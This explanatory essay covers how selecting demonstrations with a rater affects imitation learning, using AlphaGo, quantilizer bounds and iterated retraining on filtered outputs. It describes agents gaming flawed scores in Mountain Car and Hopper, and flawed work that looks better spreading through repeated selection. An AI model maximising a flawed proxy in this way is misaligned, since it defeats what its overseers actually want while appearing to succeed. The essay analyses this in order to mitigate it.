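| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-taught for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The self-taught network also predicted winners better, so part of its advantage probably came from judging positions.

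Amateurs played the KGS games, so this clone did not copy the best players. But AlphaGo Master, another version of the program, beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games, and an exact copy of any of those professionals would presumably have lost too. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had started from human games before improving through self-play, but it also used hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain its defeat.

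### Moves that nobody plays

Experts share mistakes partly because they learn from one another, and one opinion can spread quickly. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes how Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised a particular eighth move in one opening in 1996. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable win rate, but it soon vanished from professional games. Go Seigen may have been right. Later professional games can't show whether he was, because nobody played the move in them.

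Filtering the data by player, game or single move cannot recover a good move that every professional has ruled out, because even a superhuman rater can only choose among the moves that people made. A neural network may give some probability to a move missing from its data, but nothing in the training indicates that the move is good.

If a few professionals did play the move, a superhuman rater could pick out those records. Ranking the players by skill would help only if those who chose the move were stronger than the rest, and a majority vote would discard the move.

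### Professional play after AlphaGo

If professionals shared mistakes that a stronger player could point out, they should have improved once such a player was available. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this on more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice.

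Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions. No selection from the earlier games could have supplied them. Some may have been new only because the position was new, so the finding doesn't show that earlier players had considered and rejected all of them.

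The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), a study of elite chess players, cites two earlier studies of Go. In the first, decision quality stayed roughly stable until a free program based on the new methods appeared in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years before levelling off. In the second, players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

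Beheim analysed 118,348 human Go games played between 1600 and 2024 and found that Go programs caused only a brief, modest change in how games begin. The pace of change peaked in 2018 and later returned to its earlier level, and no new families of openings appeared. Programs that had never seen a human game had largely rediscovered the openings that people already preferred. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, therefore seems to have been too harsh, at least about openings, when he said after losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

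Beheim's result is compatible with the improvement that Shin and colleagues found, because Beheim measured which openings people chose, not how good their moves were. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites work in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human games. The program's moves matched the human moves increasingly often over that period, with a steep rise after 2017. Human players had therefore been slowly correcting some of their shared mistakes on their own.

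### A limit on how far an error can spread

Selection can also make a mistake more common than it was among the demonstrators, if the rater tends to approve of demonstrations that contain it. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proved a limit on this increase. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), summarises the idea. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a distribution of actions, such as those people usually take. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applies this to imitation by keeping the top fraction q of demonstrations and cloning them.

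Let E be any behaviour that a demonstration may contain. The proof needs only the definition of a conditional probability:

$$P(E\mid \text{kept}) = \frac{P(E \text{ and kept})}{P(\text{kept})} = \frac{P(E \text{ and kept})}{q} \le \frac{P(E)}{q}$$

The inequality holds however bad the rater is, because the kept demonstrations that contain E cannot outnumber all the demonstrations that contain it. If the engineer keeps the top tenth, an error in 5% of all demonstrations can appear in at most 50% of those kept, and a disaster that occurs once in a million can rise to at most once in 100,000.

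The limit protects against rare disasters only if the demonstrators rarely cause them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a related bound for plain imitation and argues that the factor by which a probability rises matters more than the rise in percentage points. A rise from 1% to 2% is much less worrying than a rise from one in a billion to 1%.

The limit also assumes that the clone samples its actions. If filtering the records raises an error's share from 5% to 50% for some situation, and no other action is as common, a clone that always picks the most common action will make the error every time. *When to use quantilization*, an online essay, makes a similar point that methods mixing imitation with maximising a score tend to settle on a single action, so there is no limit to the harm they can do.

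Selecting actions separately at each step also weakens the protection. An engineer who keeps the better half of whole attempts can at most double the frequency of any sequence of actions. If the engineer instead keeps the better half of the actions at each of ten steps, a sequence can become up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as common.

The same limit applies to improvement. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the commentators and Lee Sedol. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. If that estimate is right, keeping only the top 1% of human records could raise the move's share to at most 1%. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the general point that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful.

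### How strict the rater should be

Carey divides a demonstration's value into the part the rater scores and a hidden part the score leaves out. Suppose the hidden part never adds value and lowers it by an average of k points across the demonstrators. By the limit above, selection can raise this average loss to at most k/q points.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 12, and the hidden loss averages 2 points.

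| Demonstrations kept | Average score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Top half | 60 | 4 | 56 |
| Top tenth | 71 | 20 | 51 |
| Top hundredth | 82 | 200 | −118 |

A stricter cut always raises the average score, but here the worst-case guarantee is better for the top half than for the top tenth. In the worst case, the rater happens to favour the demonstrations with the most serious hidden flaws.

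Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on how much it multiplies each action's probability can earn a higher score. A quantilizer earns the highest score by giving the top-rated actions as much probability as the limit allows.

The guarantee is weaker if the hidden part can also be a benefit, and it disappears if that benefit has no upper limit. A small average harm may then consist of large harms mostly offset by large benefits, and selection could keep the harms while discarding the benefits. Carey showed that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

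### Human demonstrations and deliberately flawed scores

Carey tested selection on human recordings of three simulated tasks, ranking them by scores that left out part of what mattered.

| Task | True aim | Flawed score |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley as quickly as possible | How far right the car is |
| Hopper | Stay upright and hop forwards | How far the robot leans forwards |
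| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Points, however earned |

Programs that learned by trial and error to maximise the flawed score did badly on the true aim in all three tasks. In Mountain Car, the program stayed on the hill to the right instead of driving to the finish, and in Hopper, it leaned forwards until it fell. The selective clones did better.

Selection rarely improved on plain imitation. On Hopper, clones of the top 1% did substantially better than clones of everyone, but less strict selection made little difference. People who leaned further in their recordings also tended to hop better, so the flawed score was a useful guide within the range of human behaviour. On the other two tasks, the selective clones did somewhat worse than the plain ones.

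The theory predicted the opposite pattern, because Video Pinball was the only game where the possible hidden benefit was capped, at zero. However, the guarantee assumes a perfect clone, and these clones had little training data. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four recordings. The experiment is therefore better evidence that maximising a flawed score is dangerous than that selecting recordings by a flawed score is useful.

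### Ten rounds of retraining

After training a clone, engineers often let it make new attempts, keep the ones that pass and train again. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of language models that carry out research tasks, lists repeated training on a model's own output as one of two main ways to build training sets automatically.

Suppose that 5% of demonstrations contain an error that makes the work look better. Work with the error passes the rater 90% of the time, and sound work passes 50% of the time. After one round, the share with the error is:

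$$\frac{0.05\times 0.9}{0.05\times 0.9 + 0.95\times 0.5} = 8.7\%$$

The rater keeps 52% of the demonstrations, so the limit for this round is 5%/0.52, or 9.6%. Each further round multiplies the odds of the error by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8:

| Rounds of selection | Attempts with the error | Attempts that pass the rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 52% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 53% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 56% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 70% |
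| 10 | 94.9% | 88% |

Someone who monitors only the pass rate will see steady improvement while sound work almost disappears. Averaging several ratings of each attempt reduces the effect of luck on the scores, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the ratings share. Labelling every human correction as good can have a similar effect if the people correcting share a bad habit.

The error spreads this far only if the two pass rates stay the same. Suppose the rater approves of some visible trait, such as a neat layout, that 90% of the flawed attempts and 50% of the sound ones have. After one round, every kept attempt has the trait, so a perfect clone's attempts all have it too, and all pass. Further rounds of selection then leave the error at 8.7%. Real cases probably fall in between. Rating the same recordings again would not spread the error either, if the rater gives the same verdict each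 time.

*CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents that operate computers. In its imitation stage, each round restarts from the same base model, as in RECAP, and trains on the verified recordings from every round so far. An error in the recordings remains after the restart, but keeping the older recordings slows its spread. If every round in the example added the same number of kept attempts, about 26% of the training set would contain the error after ten rounds, instead of 95%.

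### Approval as a reward

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) explains why cloning selected data can have effects like these. It shows that such cloning is a way of maximising a reward for passing the filter.

Let p(τ) be the probability that the clone produces attempt τ, and D(τ) the probability that the demonstrators do. Let R(τ) be 1 if the attempt passes the rater and 0 otherwise. The clone's pass rate, J, is:

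$$J = \sum_\tau p(\tau)R(\tau) = \sum_\tau D(\tau)\,\frac{p(\tau)}{D(\tau)}\,R(\tau)$$

This assumes that the clone produces only attempts that the demonstrators might have produced. For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + ln x. Applying this to p(τ)/D(τ) gives:

$$J \ge \sum_\tau D(\tau)R(\tau)\left(1+\ln\frac{p(\tau)}{D(\tau)}\right) = q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}[\ln p(\tau)] + C$$

Here q is the share of demonstrations that pass, and C does not depend on the clone. Behaviour cloning on the kept demonstrations raises the average of ln p(τ), so it raises a lower bound on the pass rate. The proof holds even if the rater is wrong, so selection moves a clone away from what the demonstrators did and towards whatever the rater approves of.

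The bound becomes looser as the clone's behavior differs more from the demonstrators'. Suppose the rater keeps a tenth of the demonstrations and always gives the same attempt the same verdict. A clone of everyone passes 10% of the time, which exactly matches the bound. A perfect clone of the kept tenth passes every time, although the bound guarantees only 33%.

One round of cloning is still much weaker than full reward maximisation. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training only on accepted samples keeps a model close to those samples, which limits its progress until it produces new ones. Staying close to the samples also limits the damage from a bad rater.

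Qin and Springenberg propose giving some of the kept examples more weight as training proceeds, which tightens the bound. In their tests, this beat ordinary cloning of the same data on mathematical reasoning. But the weighting also brings training closer to maximising the reward. A clone whose attempts all pass gets the highest possible reward however often it makes the hidden error, so the 1/q limit no longer applies. They recommend avoiding extreme weights, which make training unstable.

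### When the rater is right

Repeated selection removes errors as quickly as it can spread them. If the pass rates in the example are reversed, so that sound work passes 90% of the time and flawed work 50%, one round lowers the share of demonstrations with the error from 5% to 2.8%, and ten rounds lower it to about 0.015%. Even an error in 60% of demonstrations, which a majority vote would keep, falls to 0.4% after ten rounds.

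An engineer who isn't sure of the rater can stop after one round. A single round that keeps half of the demonstrations can at most double an error's frequency, whereas ten could multiply it by up to 1,024. But stopping early gives up most of the benefit of a good rater, so before starting another round, it makes sense to have someone check a sample of the kept demonstrations for errors the rater may have missed.

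That check works only if the checker can recognise the error. Checkers and raters from the same profession as the demonstrators may share its mistaken beliefs. Suppose 5% of players choose an unfashionable move that is better than the customary one. If expert raters pass the better move 50% of the time and the customary move 90% of the time, selection removes the better move at the same rate as it removed the error above. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because its training relied on the results of games rather than anyone's opinion of the moves.
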